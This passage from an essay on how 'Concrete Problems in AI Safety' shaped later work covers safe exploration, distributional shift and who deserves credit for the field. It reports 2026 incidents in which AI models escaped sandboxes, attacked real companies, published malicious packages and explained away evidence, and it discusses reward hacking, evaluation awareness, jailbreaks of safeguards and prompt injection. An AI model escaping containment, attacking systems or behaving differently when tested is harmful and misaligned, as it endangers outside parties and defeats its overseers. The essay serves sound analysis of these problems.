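Nearly all of this came from earlier research. Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems and cited two reviews of it. One was *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015) by Javier García and Fernando Fernández of the Universidad Carlos III in Madrid, who divided the field into methods that change what the agent maximises and methods that change how it explores. In 2016 the field lacked tests with deep neural networks, at least for the risk-sensitive methods.

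### A limit on average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps a separate score for harm, called the cost. The agent's problem is to

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

where E stands for the average over many runs and d is a limit that the designer sets. The designer no longer has to decide how many clean floors are worth one broken window, only how much breakage to tolerate. Eitan Altman had set out the mathematics in a 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*.

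A limit on the average still permits disasters. Suppose a broken cup counts as 1, a fire counts as 1,000, and d is 1 per shift. A robot that breaks a cup every shift just meets the limit. So does a robot that never breaks anything but starts a fire in one shift out of a thousand, or about ten fires in 10,000 shifts. Setting d to zero would rule out both robots, but experience alone can't confirm that a robot meets that limit. After 10,000 shifts without a fire, we could be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

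Joshua Achiam, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and three colleagues brought the constrained approach to large neural networks in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). Their algorithm changes the agent's behaviour in small steps, choosing each step to maximise estimated reward while keeping estimated cost under the limit. They proved a bound on how far the true cost could exceed the limit after a step. In their experiments, simulated robots learned tasks such as collecting apples without touching bombs. The paper cites "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" on why safe exploration matters, and it extends an earlier algorithm by Schulman, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems", and others.

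### Safety Gym

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also proposed a set of toy environments with many different pitfalls. Researchers already had helicopter competitions and simulations of Mars rovers, but an agent could do well in those by learning their particular dangers. In 2019 Alex Ray, Achiam and Amodei, all at OpenAI, released such a set, Safety Gym, alongside the paper *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Three simulated robots (a simple point, a car and a four-legged machine) have to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. The rooms contain danger zones, moving obstacles and fragile vases, and the layout of each room changes at random.

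Ray and colleagues allowed an average cost of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps, where each step in a danger zone costs 1. Standard algorithms, which ignore cost, did the tasks well but went far over the limit. Algorithms that subtracted λ times the cost from the reward mostly kept to the limit, though they earned less reward. This method resembles the penalty on side effects, except that the program raises λ while the agent is over the limit and lowers it afterwards. Constrained policy optimisation often went over the limit because its estimates were too inaccurate. Achiam was an author of both studies, so the second corrected his own earlier, more favourable results.

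Even with the successful algorithms, the agent had to do damage before it learned caution, because λ rises only afterwards. The simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, so an agent that stayed exactly at the limit throughout would still have accumulated a cost of 250,000. Ray and colleagues therefore also measured the cost over all of training, which matters more for safe exploration than how the finished agent behaves.

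Later work has come largely from universities. A group at Peking University released Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to the benchmark, in 2023. Another Peking University paper that year, *Safe RLHF*, applied the constrained formula to a language model, with one learned model scoring helpfulness and another scoring harm. *SafeVLA* (2025) took a similar approach to robots that follow spoken or written instructions, training them in simulated homes. These studies show that the constrained formula can be used with modern models. They are less informative about dangers that nobody has assigned a cost, and the agent still meets the known dangers first in a simulator or in text, where mistakes are harmless.

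### How a language model explores

In reinforcement learning for language models, exploration comes from the model picking its words partly at random, not from a separate rule like R-max. The model typically attempts each task several times, and training strengthens whatever the high-scoring attempts did. Although individual words are partly random, a whole attempt can follow a coherent plan for hours. Amodei and colleagues had warned that such coherent exploration might do more harm than random actions, because a bad plan followed consistently gets further.

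A model that only produces text during training can't break much. Models in training now also run code and use tools, so companies put them in sandboxes, a form of bounded exploration. Other items on the 2016 list have counterparts too. Models learn from written demonstrations before reinforcement learning starts, and some practise searching on a stored copy of the web, which works as a simulator. The measures OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 did not include a constraint on expected cost.

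A company can undo nearly everything that happens inside a sandbox. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February after seeing signs of reward hacking, then resumed from an earlier copy. Nobody can do the same for computers outside the sandbox, so the method depends on the sandbox containing the model, and containment failed several times in 2026.

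### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI tightened its sandboxes after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In August it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also redesigned its network controls so that breaking into one part would not by itself give a model access to the internet.

On 20 September a research model reached the live internet anyway, this time during training. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the task involved searching, and that all of the model's web traffic was supposed to go to a stored copy of the web. The model found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot, which it used while trying to answer a research question. In its safety argument for the run, OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach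 the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did.

The second assumption held up better than the first. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It also decided to start a new run rather than resume training that model. Starting again was a sensible precaution because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward, so a model that gets a good answer through a gap in its containment may learn to look for such gaps.

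In October, OpenAI announced that its most advanced models would train without live internet access, using a stored version of the web (Kitson, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, 2026). That rule alone would not have prevented the September escape, because that run was already meant to work offline. Changes that test the sandboxes and stop a run when they fail are more relevant, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers both. Teams of OpenAI's models now try to break out of its sandboxes (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026), and work pauses automatically if a model reaches the internet. A central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If that system goes down, the output of the most capable research models also stops.

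Amodei and colleagues wanted a trusted fallback, and for a language model, stopping can usually serve as one. A helicopter needs a controller that can land it, but a language model takes no more actions once it stops producing text, although programs it has already started may keep running.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. It found a fourth in August. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access.

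| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
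| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed | Explained the signs away |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 noted early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It later concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026. Publishing the package required an account, which required an email address, which required a phone number. The model tried to find money to pay for a number, failed, and then found an email provider that didn't require one.

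In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe that everything it encountered was part of the exercise. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation, which had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and instead attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness.

### Was this unsafe exploration?

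"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" attributes unsafe exploration to mistaken beliefs rather than a wrong objective. This distinction can be used to test whether the incidents of 2026 count as unsafe exploration. None of them involved an agent trying things purely at random.

OpenAI's September escape fits best. It happened during training, in one of many varied attempts at a task, and the boundary meant to keep those attempts harmless was faulty. The model was trying to answer a question rather than study the filter, but this can still count as exploration, because an agent in training seldom explores for its own sake. However, there is no evidence that the model acted out of ignorance. OpenAI has not established that it would have stayed offline if it had known it was breaking a restriction, so the escape may equally have been reward hacking.

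Anthropic's incidents fit less well, because they took place in tests. The tests didn't change the models, so the models weren't learning by trial and error across a training run. They did explore within each test run, which lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. The internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had found was real, which was a safer way to learn than acting first. It misread the evidence and concluded that someone had copied the entire internet. When it realized its mistake, it stopped, as an agent with the right objective should. But when Anthropic replayed the run from various points, the model usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

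Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as real, so ignorance of that fact can't excuse the attack. Its mistake was to treat the attack as authorised. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead much less often. Better information would therefore have helped, but the model never looked for any.

Mythos 5 fails the test most clearly. In replays it continued even when it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same results without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Its main fault was disregarding evidence that the system was real, much as in the UK institute's July test. Like that attack, this one is closer to a side effect than to unsafe exploration.

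These incidents can also be read more simply, as having little to do with machine learning. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues that the Hugging Face attack was about containment, and that principles three decades old still decide how such cases end. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, he draws the same lesson from Anthropic's disclosure. Sophos sells security products, so the conclusion suits it, but Anthropic agrees that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It adds that Claude should behave properly even when the isolation fails. Both points are right, because either working isolation or a more careful model would have prevented the incidents.

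### Practice and credit

Safe exploration, in the form of isolated training, has become a requirement more clearly than preventing reward hacking or side effects has. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, even if the company never plans to release it. In September a breach stopped the training of OpenAI's best models. OpenAI also says models and their safeguards must now pass a safety review before they move from research to use by staff, and again before release. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks in the summer and kept some closed until people had reviewed them. It also asks outside testers to run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default and to let the model look for holes in the sandbox first. Testers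 are also asked to make sure the exercise has a solution, because an agent given an impossible task tends to look for a way around it.

The companies still set these rules themselves, and OpenAI decided for itself when its pause should end. That may change, because in November California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments, and asked a court to order safeguards.

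Academic machine learning researchers deserve the credit for naming the problem. Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley published *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* in 2012, and they were not the first to use the phrase. Academic researchers also proposed most of the methods, with help from control theory and operations research. Achiam and his colleagues share the credit for showing that constraints can work with deep learning and for finding out how often they fail. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" contributed directly by calling for a benchmark, which one of its authors later helped to build.

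Frontier laboratories, however, mostly use isolation, an older idea from computer security. In 1973 Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to run an untrusted program without letting it leak information. Two years later Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder recommended giving every program the fewest privileges it needs and refusing access unless a rule allows it. Anthropic's computing clusters follow the second recommendation closely by blocking all outgoing traffic by default. Computer security deserves most of the credit for proposing isolation and for making it work on ordinary software.

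The alignment community can claim credit for warning early that a sandboxed program might try to escape. In 2002 Yudkowsky staged conversations in which he played an AI that tried to persuade a person to release it. He was worried about persuasion, but the agents of 2026 found gaps in filters and previously unknown bugs. Nobody has yet shown that isolation holds against the most capable models. OpenAI's sandboxes failed in July and again in September, and the company does not claim that the new ones are impossible to breach.

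## Robustness to distributional shift

Even a system that performed perfectly in training can do harm when it later encounters something its training did not cover. Amodei and colleagues imagine an office robot that has never seen a pet and tries to wash one with soap.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes the problem with two distributions. A model learns from data drawn from one distribution, p₀, and is then used on data from another, p*. Its designers usually have many examples with the right answers from p₀, but few or none from p*. The goal is for the model to "perform reasonably" on p*, which means that it often does well and can detect when it is doing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. If a medical program is confident in a wrong diagnosis, it won't flag the diagnosis for a person to check.

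### Accuracy, detection and attacks

"Robustness" refers to several abilities that a system can have separately. One is staying accurate when conditions change, as when a robot trained in offices also cleans factories well. Another is detecting unfamiliar inputs, as when a robot stops and calls somebody whenever it sees an animal, even if it can't clean around one. A third is resisting inputs that an attacker has chosen, such as a sticker designed to make the robot mistake a door for a wall.

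Success at one of these is little evidence of success at the others. Suppose the robot misjudges one floor pattern in a hundred. It makes mistakes about 1% of the time in buildings picked at random, but an attacker who learns which pattern it misjudges can lay that pattern everywhere and make it fail every time. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" classed attacks as a security problem, so its section on distributional shift covers only accuracy and detection.

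### Reweighting the data

Suppose a program looks at photographs of floors and predicts whether a harsh detergent is safe to use on each one. Its training data are 90% office floors and 10% factory floors. It is wrong about 2% of office floors and 30% of factory floors, so its overall error is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%

A customer then uses it on 10% office floors and 90% factory floors. The program has not changed, but its error is now

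0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 30% = 27.2%

Engineers who know the customer's mix can predict this figure without a single labelled photograph from the customer. With importance weighting, they count each example x in proportion to how much more common it is in use than in training:

w(x) = p*(x) / p₀(x)

An office photograph gets a weight of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, and a factory photograph gets 0.9/0.1, or 9. Of 1,000 labelled photographs, the program gets 18 of the 900 office floors wrong and 30 of the 100 factory floors. The weighted errors add up to 18 × 1/9 + 30 × 9 = 272, or 27.2% of 1,000 again. Engineers can also retrain the program with these weights, so that mistakes on factory floors count for more.

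Importance weighting makes the estimate less precise, because it now rests almost entirely on 100 factory photographs. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size:

(sum of w)² / (sum of w²) = 1,000² / (900 × 1/81 + 100 × 81) ≈ 123

The 1,000 photographs are therefore worth about as much as 123 from the customer's own mix. If factories had made up 1% of the training data and 99% of the customer's floors, the 1,000 would be worth about 10. If the training data included no factories, weighting could not correct for their absence.

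The method also assumes covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not:

p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x)

Here x is the photograph and y is whether the detergent is safe. Suppose the customer has a new floor coating that looks just like the old one but dissolves in detergent. The engineers couldn't tell this from the photographs and would still predict 27.2%. Amodei and colleagues disliked the assumption because nobody can test it without labelled data from the new setting, so a system that relies on it can fail silently.

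### Assuming less

Partially specified models rely on weaker assumptions. Suppose the robot takes w minutes per desk to clean an office, plus some variation that averages zero whatever the number of desks. Engineers can then estimate w in small offices and use it in large ones, without knowing anything else about the variation. The estimate goes wrong if large offices also have long corridors, because the variation would no longer average zero there.

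Unsupervised risk estimation goes further and estimates how often a model is wrong from data with no right answers attached. Suppose a camera, a dust sensor and a moisture sensor each judge whether a floor is dirty. They make their mistakes independently, and each is equally accurate on clean and dirty floors. Two sensors with accuracies a and b then agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

In a new building, the camera agrees with the dust sensor 74% of the time and with the moisture sensor 66% of the time, and the dust and moisture sensors agree 62% of the time. If all three do better than chance, these rates fit only accuracies of 90% for the camera, 80% for the dust sensor and 70% for the moisture sensor. The engineers have measured the accuracies without anyone inspecting a floor. But if dim light and damp air cause all three sensors to make errors at once, they will agree on wrong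 answers and appear more accurate than they are.

### Where the methods came from

Most of these ideas are decades older than the 2016 paper. Survey statisticians were weighting samples to match a population by the 1950s, and Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed covariate shift under that name in 2000. Partially specified models come from econometrics, where T. W. Anderson and Herman Rubin published early methods in 1949. In 1979, Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate doctors' error rates when nobody knows the true diagnosis, a problem similar to the example with three sensors.

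Two of the people who wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had worked on the problem themselves. One of them, Steinhardt, showed with Percy Liang, a professor at Stanford, how to estimate a model's error on unlabelled data very different from its training data. Without assuming covariate shift, they assumed only that certain parts of the input remain independent of one another once the right answer is known.

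Amodei's experience came from Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser that he and his colleagues at Baidu had trained on about 12,000 hours of English speech, some of it with added noise. On real recordings from noisy places, it still got about 22% of words wrong, compared with about 12% for human transcribers. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" drew on this work in suggesting training on many distributions at once, in the hope that a model that handles all of them will also handle a new one. As an experiment, it proposed training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset to give accurate estimates of its uncertainty on noisy and accented speech.

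### Detectors and benchmarks

In October 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel published a simple baseline for detecting unfamiliar inputs. An image classifier gives every possible label a probability, and they used the highest of these as a measure of how familiar the image was. Familiar images usually scored higher than unfamiliar ones. But the probability itself could be misleading, because a classifier of handwritten digits gave its top label a probability of 91% when shown random noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" on classifiers that fail silently, so here the link between the paper and later research is documented.

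Progress on accuracy was slower. WILDS, a benchmark that Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa, Liang and many colleagues published in 2021, collects ten datasets with shifts that occur in real applications. In one, a model trained in the ordinary way to detect tumours in tissue samples was right about 93% of the time on samples from the hospitals in its training data and about 70% on those from a new hospital. Methods designed for such shifts mostly did no better than ordinary training.

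### What broad pretraining changed

Training on much broader data helped more than the specialised methods had. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, an image model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. On a standard set of photographs, CLIP and an older classifier trained on that set were both right about 76% of the time. On sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP was right 60% of the time and the older classifier 25%.

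OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, trained on 680,000 hours of audio and released in 2022, comes close to the experiment that "Concrete Problems" proposed. It was about as accurate as a conventional system on clean recordings of people reading aloud, and made 55% fewer errors on average on other speech datasets. But Whisper doesn't reliably signal when its output is poor. In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that about 1% of the transcripts they examined contained phrases or whole sentences that nobody had said.

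The most likely explanation for both successes is that the internet contains many sketches and accents, so the training data already included similar inputs. Broad pretraining extends p₀ to cover most of p*, but doesn't teach a model how to behave on inputs outside p₀. For a language model, those inputs include new tools and events after its training data were collected. With more recent training data, Claude Mythos 5 might not have taken the year 2026 as a sign that the internet was simulated.

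### Uncertainty, attacks and consistency

Frontier laboratories seldom describe their work as research on distributional shift, but they work on several parts of the problem, including calibration. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining, but much less so after the training that turned it into an assistant.

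Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that tests encourage models to guess. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, guessing never loses points. If a wrong answer loses three points, a model that is right with probability p scores p − 3(1 − p) points on average by answering, so it should answer only when p is above 75%. On one test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini almost never declined to answer and was wrong 75% of the time. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time, while giving nearly as many right answers.

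AI labs have put more visible effort into resisting attacks. Anthropic's classifiers screen conversations for dangerous uses of biology and cybersecurity, and attackers look for wording that gets past them. Anthropic set a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 while it worked to make the classifiers more robust, accepting that they would block some harmless requests. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical way around them. It also tests its models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every such test Anthropic reported.

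These defences have become stronger, but they can still be broken. According to the UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the institute's testers needed minutes to find a general way round one generation of safeguards and several hours for the next, about 40 times as long. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested.

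Consistency concerns much smaller shifts, such as a change in how someone asks a question. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. One question shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

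Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 97% chance of answering each of four questions correctly gets all four right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so models will score lower on it than on ordinary easy questions. Even so, a company that wants to automate a task needs to know how often the model will get it wrong, and a score from a single try can be misleading. When allowed several tries, the five best models each answered at least one question in every family correctly, so they had the ability but did not use it reliably. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

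### Models that recognise tests

A company tests a model on one set of inputs and then relies on the results when the model is given different ones. If the model can tell a test from real use, it may behave differently in each, in which case the test results will not show how it behaves in real use. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this until 2015, when regulators discovered that their software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution properly only during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

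Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. It is an awkward new form of distributional shift. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discussed systems that would not notice a change in their surroundings, whereas these models notice it and may act on it. Developers want what cheema calls evaluation invariance, which means that a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes somebody is testing it.

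In one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated. The institute published the findings in December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The figure measures how often the model raised the question, not how often it concluded that it was in a test or acted differently because of it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

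Models do not always say when they recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness* cites earlier IAPS tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Anthropic therefore also examines its models' internal activity. As cheema explains, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the internal activity shows awareness of a test. The 43% reported for Mythos 5.2 is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more, meaning that the awareness shaped a choice. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

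Evidence on how awareness of being tested changes models' behaviour is mixed, but it suggests that tests make models look safer than they are. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and that adding awareness reduced it. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) described an environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but barely changed Fable 5.1's, which went from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative.

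But OpenAI researchers found the opposite. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed its results substantially, and giving it a false description of what the test measured changed them in the opposite direction.

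The two findings are compatible if models try to do what they think a test rewards. A model that believes an exercise measures honesty will avoid shortcuts, while one that believes it measures hacking skill may attack whatever it can reach. The line that peralice added fits this explanation because it identified the test as a benchmark and described what it measured. If the explanation is right, developers correcting for evaluation awareness would have to find out what the model thought each test measured, rather than assume that every model behaves a little worse in real use.

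### Testing on real conversations

Importance weighting helps little here because it works only if some of the training examples resemble what the system will meet in use, and models can distinguish most tests from real use almost perfectly. OpenAI has instead tried to make its tests look like real use. Its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details, deletes the model's last reply and has the new model write another.

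In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records came from tests. They also counted how often the model that produced the records had reasoned about being overseen.

| Source of the records | Classified as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.1% | 0.08% |
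| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a set of coding tasks | 100% | 29% |

GPT-5.2 relied mostly on obvious clues that it was being tested, such as exam-style questions. When it mistook real use for a test, the user was often trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

Realistic conversations are useful only if they also predict what a model will do after release. Williams and colleagues used a simulation to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 ways, and fixed the forecasts before looking at the real figures. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Averaged over all 20 kinds, though, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming no change.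 Its worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2.

Williams and colleagues then measured how much of the error came from distributional shift by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from the time of GPT-5.2 and on conversations from its own release. The change in what people asked mattered less than flaws in the simulation, such as imperfect copies of the tools. Without those flaws, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. But people used these two models in much the same way, and Williams and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for a model that can do something new, because people would ask it for things that no old conversation contains.

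The simulation also misses rare disasters, since a failure that happens once in ten million conversations probably won't show up in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often than they occur and then correcting for the bias, which is importance weighting in reverse. If engineers sample a dangerous kind of conversation 1,000 times as often as it occurs, they count each failure they find as a thousandth of a failure.

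### What companies require, and who did the work

Protection against attacks is the part of robustness that most clearly affects whether a company releases a model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and strong safeguards allow the company to offer Fable to everyone. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and organisations have to apply for it.

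Companies now measure evaluation awareness too. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes evaluation awareness and simulated deployment in its standard methods, and OpenAI has used the simulation results in release decisions. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a level of awareness that would block a release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

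Statisticians named distributional shift, and they share credit for the early methods with econometricians and academic machine learning researchers, including Steinhardt and Liang. Amodei and colleagues reviewed this work and did not present it as their own. Their main contribution was to treat silent failure as a safety problem, a problem that Hendrycks and Gimpel took up within months. The best evidence that accuracy under large shifts can be improved came from company teams, such as those behind CLIP and Whisper, whose main aim was to build more capable models. Defences against attack come from computer security and academic research on adversarial examples.

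The alignment community has a much better claim to having anticipated evaluation awareness. Yudkowsky described the general problem in 2013, when he warned Steinhardt about relying on simulated trials. A year later Bostrom's *Superintelligence* described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and under observation and stops once it is strong. Today's models have not shown such a long-term plan, but both warnings were that good behaviour in tests might not continue afterwards. Researchers at Apollo Research, the UK institute and the companies deserve the credit for measuring evaluation awareness in real models. OpenAI has shown that it can make tests hard to recognise, but nobody has yet shown how to train a model that reliably behaves the same way when it recognises a test.

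## The arguments over who deserves the credit

Who deserves credit for work on AI safety varies by problem, but people who argue about it usually credit academic machine learning, the alignment community, both together or neither for the whole field. Hardly anyone explains their full reasoning, so the numbered premises below include some assumptions that they leave unstated.

### "It was in the literature first"

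1. The five problems, and most of the methods against them, were in the academic literature before 2016.
2. Most safety research since then has also been ordinary academic research, with no connection to fears of human extinction.
3. Credit for a problem or a method belongs to whoever published it first.
4. So academic machine learning deserves the credit.

Premise 1 is true of safe exploration, distributional shift and learning from human preferences, but less true of the penalty on side effects, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in a forum post.

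The best evidence for premise 2 comes from Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined AI with words such as "safe", "robust" and "align", and then followed the references of 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates. The largest group, 110 papers, dealt with noisy data and outliers, while 54 dealt with unsafe exploration and 47 with data that change over time. Only 20 dealt with "undesirable behavior", a category that includes superintelligent AI and agents that bypass their reward signals. Kasirzadeh later added in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025) that roughly two-thirds of the papers propose or test a concrete remedy.

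We can't tell from the review who was first, because its yearly counts begin in 2015. They stay at 10 to 12 through 2017 and then climb to 117 in the first ten months of 2023. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh assume that the spread of deep learning explains part of the growth, but someone could use the same counts to credit "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The 2016 paper was also one of the 11 papers they started from. They left out forum posts and most preprints, where the alignment community does much of its publishing, so they were bound to find mostly academic work.

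Peer review doesn't separate the two communities either. The reviewers' most-cited examples include InstructGPT and Safety Gym, both from OpenAI teams working on safety.

One objection to premise 3 is that being first isn't enough if the author had something else in mind. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simple definition: a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. By that definition, Hidetoshi Shimodaira was not doing AI safety when he analysed covariate shift in 2000, since he wanted better statistical predictions. But a metallurgist who develops a stronger steel deserves some credit for the bridges others build with it, even if she wasn't thinking about bridges. This analogy answers the objection for methods, but it works less well for naming a problem, because somebody who describes a statistical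 bias has not yet pointed out that a medical program might be confidently wrong without any warning.

### "Nobody else was working on it"

1. Before 2016 the alignment community described important problems that academics were neglecting.
2. Worry about long-term risk is what moved people to work on those problems.
3. The community also supplied many of the people and much of the money.
4. Whoever gets neglected work started deserves the credit for its results.
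5. So the alignment community deserves the credit.

Academics certainly neglected the community. David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most of them wrote off alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion". These accounts are weaker evidence that academics neglected the problems themselves, because a researcher could find MIRI peculiar and still publish on safe exploration, as many did.

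Olah, one of the 2016 paper's authors, wrote in its announcement that most previous discussion of AI safety risks had been "very hypothetical and speculative". A defender of the community can reply that people could only speculate while AI systems were too weak to misbehave in interesting ways. That reply is fair for wireheading and for models that behave differently when watched, since people described both years before they could test for them.

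Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's finding that few papers discuss extinction is evidence against the claim about motives, but researchers don't always state their motives in print. Steinhardt and Schulman, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems", later helped write a second list of research problems, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021). It mentions "long-term and long-tail risks" and illustrates them with stop signs and a stock market crash. In a later forum post, Hendrycks explained that it was written for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive" to a full discussion of existential risk. A count of stated motives will therefore miss some people who were worried about extinction, but probably not most of them, since people seldom have a hidden motive for writing a paper on a topic like classifying noisy data.

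The evidence about people is better. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the community's "epistemic culture", meaning the habits and institutions through which it produces and spreads what it considers knowledge. They looked at web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In a summary published by Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, they conclude that the community's members now work across industry, universities and policy organisations, which ensures their continued influence on the debate. This supports the claim that the community recruits people and places them well, though influence over a debate doesn't earn anyone credit for an algorithm. Ahmed and her colleagues also studied only this community, so their work doesn't show how many of the recruits would have done similar work anyway.

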